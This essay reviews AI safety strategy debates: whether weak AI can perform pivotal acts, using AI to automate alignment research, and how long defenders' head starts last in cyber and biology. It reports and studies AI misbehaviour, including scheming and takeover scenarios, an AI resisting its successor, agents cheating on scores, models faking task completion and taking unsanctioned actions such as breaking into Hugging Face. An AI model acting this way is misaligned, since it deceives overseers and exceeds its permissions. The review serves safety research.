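*AGI Ruin* uses "weak" to mean passively safe. In that sense, the claim that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act is close to true by definition, and so hard to refute. A system that can destroy the chips in a rival's data centre can also destroy the chips in a hospital, so it is not passively safe. The only likely exceptions are cases in which the AI supplies information and somebody else supplies the power, as in Yudkowsky's example of aliens who wanted a proof. The claim is therefore more informative about pivotal acts than about what AI systems can do.

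If "weak" means less capable than a later rival, the claim is empirical, and Yudkowsky's own plan assumes it is false. He wants the first group with an AGI to stop everyone else from building a stronger one. Their AGI would be weaker than the systems it prevented, but it could succeed because they would not exist yet.

Bostrom used the word "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation put together. At most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, and whether anyone has it depends on what everybody else can do. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", which only has to be enormous by present standards. A future AI could hack far better than anything that exists now and still have no superpower, if defenders had already used systems nearly as good to secure their computers. Whether they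 would manage this depends on time, resources and the balance between offence and defence.

If "weak" means narrow, the claim is that no limited range of abilities is enough for a pivotal act, which is also an empirical claim. Yudkowsky's least bad option, an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, is narrow in the subjects it works on, but he still considers it very dangerous. He doubts narrow systems because of point 8, which implies that a system capable of a pivotal act will not stay narrow. The evidence supports this much better for neighbouring abilities than for distant ones, so as far as anyone knows, a narrow system could still perform a pivotal act.

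Arguments about weak systems go wrong when the meaning of "weak" changes partway through. For example, showing that a passively safe AI can't carry out a pivotal act doesn't establish anything about narrow systems. Similarly, today's models could be capable of building good defences against future models without being safe to use themselves.

### Weak systems that do harm

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a forum post by yrimon, argues that weaker systems may cause a catastrophe before strong ones exist. It starts from Yudkowsky's definition of a "powerful" AGI as one that can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of the human state of the art. A system could fall far short of that and still be able to bribe people into starting a nuclear war. One commenter suggested that faked video alone might persuade a missile silo crew to fire.

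The post ranks systems by two properties, intelligence and purposefulness. A system is purposeful here if all its copies work towards the same goal, whatever their users ask of them. Such a system becomes dangerous once it can break the rules without getting caught, which requires much less ability than outwitting all of humanity.

Being weaker than a later rival might give an AI system a motive to act against it. yrimon argues that an AI has as much to fear from the next model as people do until it knows how to build a successor that shares its goals. It might therefore take desperate steps that would probably fail, such as urging all its users to lobby politicians against the next model's release. A commenter thought this unlikely and expected that an AI assistant could well improve itself without first making sure that its goals would survive. yrimon's prediction depends on the AI having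 lasting goals of its own, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect these to develop quickly, since developers do not train for them directly.

Purposefulness also helps explain what Drexler hopes for. The post imagines "weak willed geniuses", highly intelligent systems that follow whatever instructions they get and whose copies share no aim. People could use some copies to guard against harm from others. A system like this would have the same capability profile as a purposeful one but would be much safer with careful users. It would still be dangerous if its users were careless or hostile, because it would pursue their aims with the same skill.

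### Whether Drexler and Yudkowsky mean the same systems

Yudkowsky asked about weak systems that were general but had little power at anything. Drexler's answer was about systems that excel at design and planning. In his 2019 account of how defences could come first, systems working at a superintelligent level build those defences.

Yudkowsky would hardly call Drexler's systems weak. *AGI Ruin* counts an AI as dangerous if it can design nanotechnology and get onto the internet to pay someone to mix the ingredients. A superb engineer that also plans strategy has most of the abilities this requires. Drexler's answer therefore does not show that the weaker systems Yudkowsky had in mind could do enough, and Yudkowsky's argument that weak general systems are useless does not apply to the systems Drexler described.

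They still disagree about whether developers can build systems good enough for Drexler's purposes without also giving them the abilities and aims that would make them dangerous. The prospects are better in engineering design than in strategic planning, since much of engineering design concerns materials, loads and circuits. Alexander pointed out that a task with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, seems to need the common sense that people get from knowing about thousands of different subjects. Drexler agrees that strategic planning needs broad knowledge and reasoning, but still thinks a system could provide it as a service without being an agent.

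But a good strategic planner has to predict what its opponents will believe and do, and that ability is much of what it would need to deceive its operators. Drexler's precautions could make a capable planner safe to consult without making it weak.

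## Whether a system can be both safe and useful enough

Passive safety depends on what an AI is unable to do, but people can also restrict what a capable AI has the opportunity to do, as Drexler's task limits do. In March 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith based a strategy partly on this idea. He called it "AI for AI safety", meaning the use of the best available AI systems to make people better at handling the risks of AI.

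### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which helps them build the next system faster. In the safety loop, people use AI they can handle safely to improve their methods for making AI safe, their estimates of how dangerous it is, and their ability to hold back when necessary. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI to improve all three further.

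The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Suppose the most capable system scores 100 on some scale, and people can safely handle up to 120. If capability grows by 10 percent a month and the safe limit by 5 percent, capability passes the limit after about four months. If people slow capability growth to 5 percent, capability never passes the limit. But restraint also slows the safety loop, because safety researchers wait longer for better AI help.

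Carlsmith's greatest fear is that AI will speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. He therefore wants AI to do as much safety work as possible. It could do alignment research, fix insecure software, watch for escaped AIs, forecast risks and work out deals that rivals can verify. Like Christiano, he doesn't think any one of these jobs has to be pivotal.

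His "sweet spot" is a range of capability in which AI could radically improve how people handle the risk but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Unlike passive safety, it depends on those precautions. An AI that could do great harm on an open network might be able to do very little on a closed one, so people can widen the sweet spot by improving their defences. Different jobs may also have different sweet spots. Helping governments negotiate, for example, might take less ability than alignment research.

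If people can only slow AI development for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing it in the sweet spot. If they pause earlier, they have weaker AI to work with, and if they pause later, they have to work with systems that could take over. He admits this argument isn't decisive. Early pauses could give governments practice that makes later ones easier, and people have good reason to doubt a developer who rushes to build dangerous systems while promising to slow down at the last moment.

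Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Within the zone, a system that could take over only if thousands of copies cooperated on a difficult plan is less dangerous than one that could do it alone in several easy ways. Carlsmith expects that superintelligent systems will eventually need safe motives, because restrictions alone probably won't contain them.

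Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot exists. AI might become able to take over before it becomes able to help much, or developers might pass through the useful range too quickly. One reader objected to treating capability as a single scale, and Carlsmith agrees that this is a simplification. If capability is treated as a profile of different abilities, the sweet spot consists of systems that are strong at useful tasks and weak at dangerous ones, like system A in the earlier example. The reader also pointed out that different developers have different safe limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

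### Three objections and Carlsmith's answers

Carlsmith considers three objections fundamental. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, AIs that want power may sabotage the work, and any AI able to help may also be able to take over. He answered these objections a month later in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he applied them to the use of AI he considers most important. He aims for AI that matches top human experts at alignment research, and he expects such AI to be much easier to make safe than a superintelligence. It could then help people make a superintelligence safe.

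Checking is a more serious problem for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith is most optimistic where a method's success can be measured with a number, and fairly optimistic about research that resembles ordinary experimental science. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding whether a whole safety strategy makes sense, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Philosophers and political thinkers have worked this way for centuries and still disagree about much.

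He suggests automating the experimental part first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, this would show that people can sometimes get reliable answers from an AI in a subject they cannot judge themselves. This is a good test for physics, but it is weaker evidence about conceptual research, which has no agreed set of answers to hold back.

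Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem of checking, since it slows the automation of medicine, business planning and AI research. But they might solve it for alignment only after AI has sped up capabilities research.

The objection about sabotage concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards power while appearing to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do expert alignment research might not scheme at all, particularly if developers build them soon and much like present models. An AI that runs short experiments may not need long-term goals or a detailed understanding of its own situation. If such AIs did scheme, people might still detect and prevent it. As a last resort, people could use schemers for work that can be checked thoroughly, but he finds this frightening and would first look for another plan.

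Carlsmith argues that AIs able to seize control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, somebody will probably have AIs that can do this research before anyone loses control. There could then be a period when AIs can do the research but can't yet take over, though it could last a week or several years.

He has no clever answer to the practical problems. Developers may start too late, spend too little or find that AI learns capabilities research long before it learns safety research.

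### Whether an AI able to solve alignment would already rebel

In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) doubts that people could use any such gap. He is responding to a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about AIs that surpass top experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy and are almost perfectly aligned with their developer's wishes.

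Rogero points out that instructions conflict and leave things out. An AI that asked a person about every trade-off would never get any work done, and one that asks only about the important trade-offs has to judge which those are. An AI that does this well must be good at reconciling competing aims, so Rogero expects it to be good at understanding its own aims. Alignment research would also have it spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want. Rogero concludes that it would notice that its aims differ from those of its developers, and would have no reason to help them correct the difference.

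He thought it more than 90 percent likely that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to wonder why it should. He gave developers a 2 percent chance of finding a level of capability that is both safe and useful enough, and staying at it.

Rogero also expects little from less capable systems. He quotes a colleague's prediction that slightly superhuman AIs would admit they were stumped, refuse or subvert the work, lead people into disaster with confident mistakes, or visibly make no progress. This list leaves out the possibility that an AI solves a limited part of the problem in a way people can check.

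In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that an AI might know it was misaligned and still do useful work, in which case people would not need to keep it ignorant. Rogero answered that an AI able to solve alignment could probably also escape human control.

Greenblatt questioned the assumption that the AI would be misaligned. He agreed that AIs this capable would be a serious threat and could probably take over if people deployed them widely for several years without strong precautions. But he thought the AIs might not scheme if developers worked to prevent it, or even by default. Rogero replied that anyone who could build a powerful AI with the right goals would not need its help to solve alignment.

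That reply depends on how aligned the helper needs to be. Rogero meant an AI that fully shares human values and would still hold them after thinking them over. Greenblatt meant one that reliably does what people intend while it works on safety, including on tasks they find hard to check. He thinks people could achieve this for AIs slightly better than human experts without knowing how to achieve it for a superintelligence. If he is right, such an AI could help with the next, harder step. Rogero thinks that understanding AI minds well enough for the easier case would mostly be enough for the harder one too.

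Simon Lermen, another commenter, compared alignment to digging at a site where nobody knows what lies underground. If it is all sand, enough AI workers can shovel it away. He thinks they are more likely to hit rock after a while, meaning problems that need a genius and that no amount of human-level work could solve. The sweet spot where an AI is both safe and useful enough would then be smaller, because an AI would have to be much more capable to be useful.

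### How a weaker model can train a stronger one

In the safety loop, each system has to help make a more capable one safe. Researchers study a simple version of this by training a strong model on examples that a weak model has labeled, sometimes wrongly. They hope the strong model will learn what the task is without copying the mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

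Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in December 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. The strong models consistently outperformed their weak teachers. When the training method gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

Their measure of success is called "performance gap recovered":

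(trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60, the strong model scores 72 after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80. The strong model gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so it recovered 0.6 of the gap. A result of 0 means it did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

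Researchers need correct answers to calculate this, but nobody would have them for problems too hard for people to check, the case that matters most. Researchers can only test the method on problems people can check and hope it also works on harder ones.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. On a task of judging which of two chat replies people would prefer, they recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, the result would rise from 64.6 to 79.4. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

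The agents' methods did not work everywhere. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming. One succeeded at both, but the other failed at programming. When the researchers used one of the best methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted, so a high score did not always mean a good method.

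### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Earlier, in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent to correct safety failures, and it reduced faults such as flattery and political bias in language models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the same kind of work on a larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train each of ten common failures out of a small model.

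Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and waited for an AI monitor to approve the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to have the small model imitate a stronger one, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

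The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method had covered, combined across three to five tests. The researchers used a geometric mean, so a method that covered 80 percent of the distance on two tests and none on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 53. The best methods achieved these scores:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
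| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
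| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

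The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, compared with 85 percent for the agents. However, the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The agents' top scores also include some luck, since each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score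 by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest having people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The experiment closest to Carlsmith's safety loop used a weaker model to correct a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, was assigned to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 percent.

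This is evidence against the view that AIs cannot help until somebody has solved alignment, at least for faults people can measure. It is weaker evidence for cases where the models differ greatly in ability, since these two were only two points apart. The early version had also received some alignment training already. Sonnet 5 worked to improve its score on the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover many others, so the similar scores do not mean that the two models were equally safe. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

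The agents sometimes cheated here too. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. But the monitor that confirmed these cases ran the same model as the agents, so it may have overlooked some of the same things they did. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

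### Mistakes that nobody notices

Rogero expects a capable AI to turn against its developers, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, argue that automated research could fail even with AIs that are trying to help (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*). Before a developer can decide that the next system is safe enough to use, someone has to combine many experiments into one estimate of the chance that the system is scheming, and people are poor judges of whether such an estimate is right.

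Part of the difficulty is that developers can't directly test whether a powerful AI would seize control, because they would have to give it the chance to do so. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these about the system itself.

Another difficulty is that studies, like Drexler's critics, add little evidence if they all make the same mistake. If there is a 5 percent chance that ten studies share a false assumption that hides a dangerous fault, there is at least a 5 percent chance that all ten miss the fault. More studies by copies of the same AI may not reduce that chance.

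Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Some current failures are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

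Scientists usually correct their mistakes as they go. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did no serious harm. A developer who wrongly declares a powerful AI safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The risk of such a mistake also grows if each system helps to assess its successor. With a 95 percent chance of a correct assessment each time, a developer has about a 60 percent chance of getting ten in a row right.

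Chen and colleagues accept this concern but argue that their task largely avoids it, because they use tests rather than a person's impression to judge whether a method works. That is a good reason to trust their results on the ten failures. But someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters, and a new or rare failure may have no test. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment far slower than the half-hour training runs in the study.

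Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AIs on research that people can check, and study whether the AIs also do good work on research that people can't check. They could also divide hard judgments into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither approach yet has a good way to handle overlapping evidence.

### Whether present systems are still passively safe

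The AIs doing this research are useful but not reliably harmless. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) with safeguards off. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

The institute's count measures how often systems went beyond what they were allowed to do, not how much damage they could have caused. An unauthorised request to a website and an attack on a hospital would each count as one action. Passive safety is also about what a system can do, whereas these runs partly measure what it tends to do, so a system that behaved perfectly in all 122 runs could still be able to do great harm.

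The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence about ability. If agents can break into a real company's computers, weakness alone cannot be what makes them safe, at least in hacking. That ability is still far short of what it would take to disempower humanity. It could therefore be that present systems are no longer passively safe but are still in Carlsmith's sweet spot, if people's precautions hold and the systems are useful enough. The runs with safeguards off cannot settle whether those precautions hold, because they remove some of the protection that his definition counts.

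## Whether a head start for defenders lasts

A head start is the time in which defenders have a given AI capability and attackers do not. Even if defenders have AI systems that are safe and useful enough, attackers will eventually have equally good ones. Drexler claims that defenders can move first, which will help them little unless the defenses they build during the head start still work after it ends, including against AI systems stronger than those that helped build them.

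### Why attack can gain first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the ratio of attacker to defender spending needed for a successful attack can change as both sides invest more. People often describe this ratio as fixed, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence would need $6 million to overcome a $2 million one.

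They give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little, because an invader can go around it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each finding one flaw per unit of effort until none are left. If attackers put in effort A and defenders put in effort D, the expected number of zero-days is:

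min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The number of zero-days attackers can expect is the number of flaws they find multiplied by the share that defenders missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, that is 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until each side is finding half the flaws, and help defenders after that. A head start lets defenders get through that first stage alone. If they have already found eight flaws when the attackers find their first two, the attackers can expect 0.4 zero-days instead of 1.6.

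Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain in the long run if it wins wherever it is fully in place and can be fully in place everywhere, though it could also gain in other ways. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, two of ten missiles get through, and so do twenty of a hundred. The ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage something closer to a wall, but are far from certain. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

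The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but companies constantly release new code. It also assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders because they will fix more of the flaws that attackers would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason. They thought defence would clearly benefit if its tools ever found most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has since claimed in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders have a chance to win "decisively".

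*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, because "balance" can refer to spending, damage, difficulty or the incentive to attack, and because people should try to push it towards defence whatever the answer. To judge a head start for defenders, we only need to ask how many vulnerabilities remain when attackers arrive.

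### A model with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose defenders use an AI system to find and fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws in a program each month, before attackers have anything as good. The table shows the average share of the original flaws still open on a user's computer:

| Head start | Everyone installs the fixes | Half of users install them | Everyone installs them, but 10% of flaws are visible only to a stronger system |
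|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| 6 months | 26% | 63% | 34% |
| 12 months | 7% | 53% | 16% |
| 24 months | Under 1% | 50% | 10% |

When only half of users install the fixes, the other half keep every flaw, so more time helps less and less. Getting more users to install the fixes can help more than a longer head start. With a four-month head start and 90 percent of users installing the fixes, 47 percent of the flaws stay open on average. With a six-month head start and half of users installing them, 63 percent stay open.

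The last column is closest to the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky. If the program began with 1,000 flaws, 100 would remain however long the defenders worked, because their system can't find them. Attackers who later obtain the same system can't find those flaws either, but a stronger system can find all 100 and may need only one. Weak defenders could therefore be well protected against attackers at their own level but still vulnerable to a strong one.

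This doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, because the 10 percent figure is invented and an intruder who uses one flaw may still face other barriers. Defenders might also get the stronger system before attackers do and start fixing the remaining flaws. But they would need a new head start with every generation of AI, and would not have one if the stronger system were itself the attacker.

New code also limits how far the number of flaws can fall. If developers add flaws equal to 5 percent of the original number each month, the total settles at 25 percent of the original, even if everyone installs every fix and no flaw is hidden.

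Engineers can remove a whole class of flaws without finding each one. If they rewrite a program in a language that checks every use of memory, they eliminate a class of memory errors, including those that no existing system could find. Formal verification can likewise rule out violations of any property that engineers prove. If six in ten of the hidden flaws were memory errors, the rewrite would reduce the hidden share from 10 percent of the original flaws to 4 percent.

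Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in finance. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, modelled attackers and defenders whose AI improves over time. Taking away an agent's ability to do something catastrophic keeps protecting a bank however capable attackers become, whereas a detector has to improve every time they do. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative, so they show how the two kinds of protection differ but not how much either is worth. But a bank that stops its agents from making payments also loses whatever it was using them for.

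### How long defenders have

One way to estimate the head start is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor users and block them. Once an open-weight model matches an earlier closed one, criminals can use the same abilities without being monitored.

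In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had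 no active defenders, so these results do not show how the models would do against a well-guarded company.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

Other tests suggest a longer lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer open-weight model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that were true of Epoch AI's four-month figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months. In the model above, an eight-month lag would leave 17 percent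 of flaws open if everyone installed the fixes, and 58 percent if half of users did.

These lags measure how soon other people get abilities that the leading developers already have. Yudkowsky's "six months" looks similar, but he was asking about the time between weak AGI and stronger systems that could destroy the world. If a leading developer's newest model is itself the danger, what matters is how quickly that developer moves from one level of ability to the next, not how far behind the open-weight models are. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since its testing began. AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat them.

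Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests, because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. But attackers who can read the changed code may not need the reports. People who don't update could then be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

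Developers can lengthen the head start by releasing models later. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back the model's weights while it finished safety work. After release, though, the same ability keeps getting cheaper to run. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Abilities that once needed a data centre can end up on a laptop, where nobody can monitor their use. AISI's figures also show a fall in price, with a full attempt on the simulated network costing about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

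### Late adopters and other weak points

In the model, half of users never install the fixes. Real organisations can also be slow to install them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

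Murphy and Stone call such firms "trailing-edge organizations" and think their neglect of security has often been a reasonable gamble. The gamble stops being reasonable when cheap AI agents make small targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm would bring in $1,000 on average. No criminal motivated by money would spend $5,000 on skilled labour for it, but many would spend $50 on computing. Firms tend to increase their security spending sharply only after an attack succeeds, and by then the head start is over.

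Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic long-run result requires defenders to keep investing, but many firms may not invest enough. Small firms get some protection automatically through products from companies such as Apple and Google, but many firms also run old or custom software that no large vendor will fix. Firms also rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so they have less reason to prevent one than society does.

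Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company that finds a flaw in a hospital's network can't fix it without permission, which may take weeks to get, while a criminal can exploit it without asking. The law restrains attackers too, since police have arrested people behind especially damaging attacks. Investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as how they design their tools or which code they reuse. Attackers may leave fewer of these traces when AI does the work, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter a misaligned AI.

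Defenders can at least slow attacks down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions doing this with human approval for risky actions, limits on how fast data can leave a network, and account lock-outs. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. The paper finds that the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect intruders relative to how fast intruders get past each defence.

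Independent layers of defence help for a similar reason. If each layer stops 90 percent of attacks, three layers let through one attack in a thousand and four let through one in ten thousand, so an extra layer makes up for ten times as many attacks. This depends on the layers not sharing a weakness, which is the same concern Drexler's critics raise.

Even excellent computer security covers only one domain. An attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe can choose between computer networks, disease, weapons and manipulation, while defenders have to stop attacks in all of them. If defenders had a 95 percent chance of stopping attacks in each of five domains, independently of the others, they would have only a 77 percent chance of stopping them in all five. Attackers who look for the weakest domain could lower that chance further. Nagaraj and Lee's model includes a version of this problem, in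 which spending more on detection pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards harm that detectors can't stop.

Some of that harm is irreversible. A company can restore deleted files from a backup but can't make stolen secrets private again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection and recovery cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that nobody can intercept the action before it takes effect, so a required delay before large payments might still help. For harms on the scale Yudkowsky fears, the defences have to work the first time, whereas most computer security has improved through repeated failure.

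### Why biology is harder than software

A cyberattack requires little more than a laptop, while making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and materials that governments can control. Biological attacks are therefore harder to start, but a contagious disease can spread without further effort from the attacker.

Defence is also slower in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took until December. AI could shorten design further without saving much time overall.

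The main biological defences work at different stages:

- **Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A new sequence may not resemble anything on the list, and a buyer can look for a company that doesn't check.
- **Early detection.** Laboratories sequence genetic material from sewage, travellers or patients to notice an outbreak sooner. This saves time but stops nothing by itself.
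- **Vaccines and drugs.** These can work extremely well, but most target one pathogen or a group of related ones.
- **Physical barriers.** Good masks, filtered air and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the spread of almost any airborne pathogen, whoever designed it.

In biology, physical barriers come closest to removing a whole class of flaws, because they don't depend on predicting the attack. Defenders could stockpile masks during a short head start, but improving the air in most public buildings would take years. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each one, so vaccines seem unable to reach the saturation that eventually favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model.

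Having the stronger AI may not be enough for defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable system for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. An antidote can be much harder to find than a poison. Defenders with the stronger AI could therefore lose to attackers with a weaker one, an outcome that ranking AI systems on a single scale would not predict.

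AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models first matched experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry in 2024, and have since exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60 percent. Models are also increasingly able to help with laboratory work in real time. This help is useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so these results do not show whether defenders or attackers gain more.

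*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence for such an important claim, but vaccines are slow to produce and there is no quick fix for human bodies, which also suggests that attackers have the advantage.

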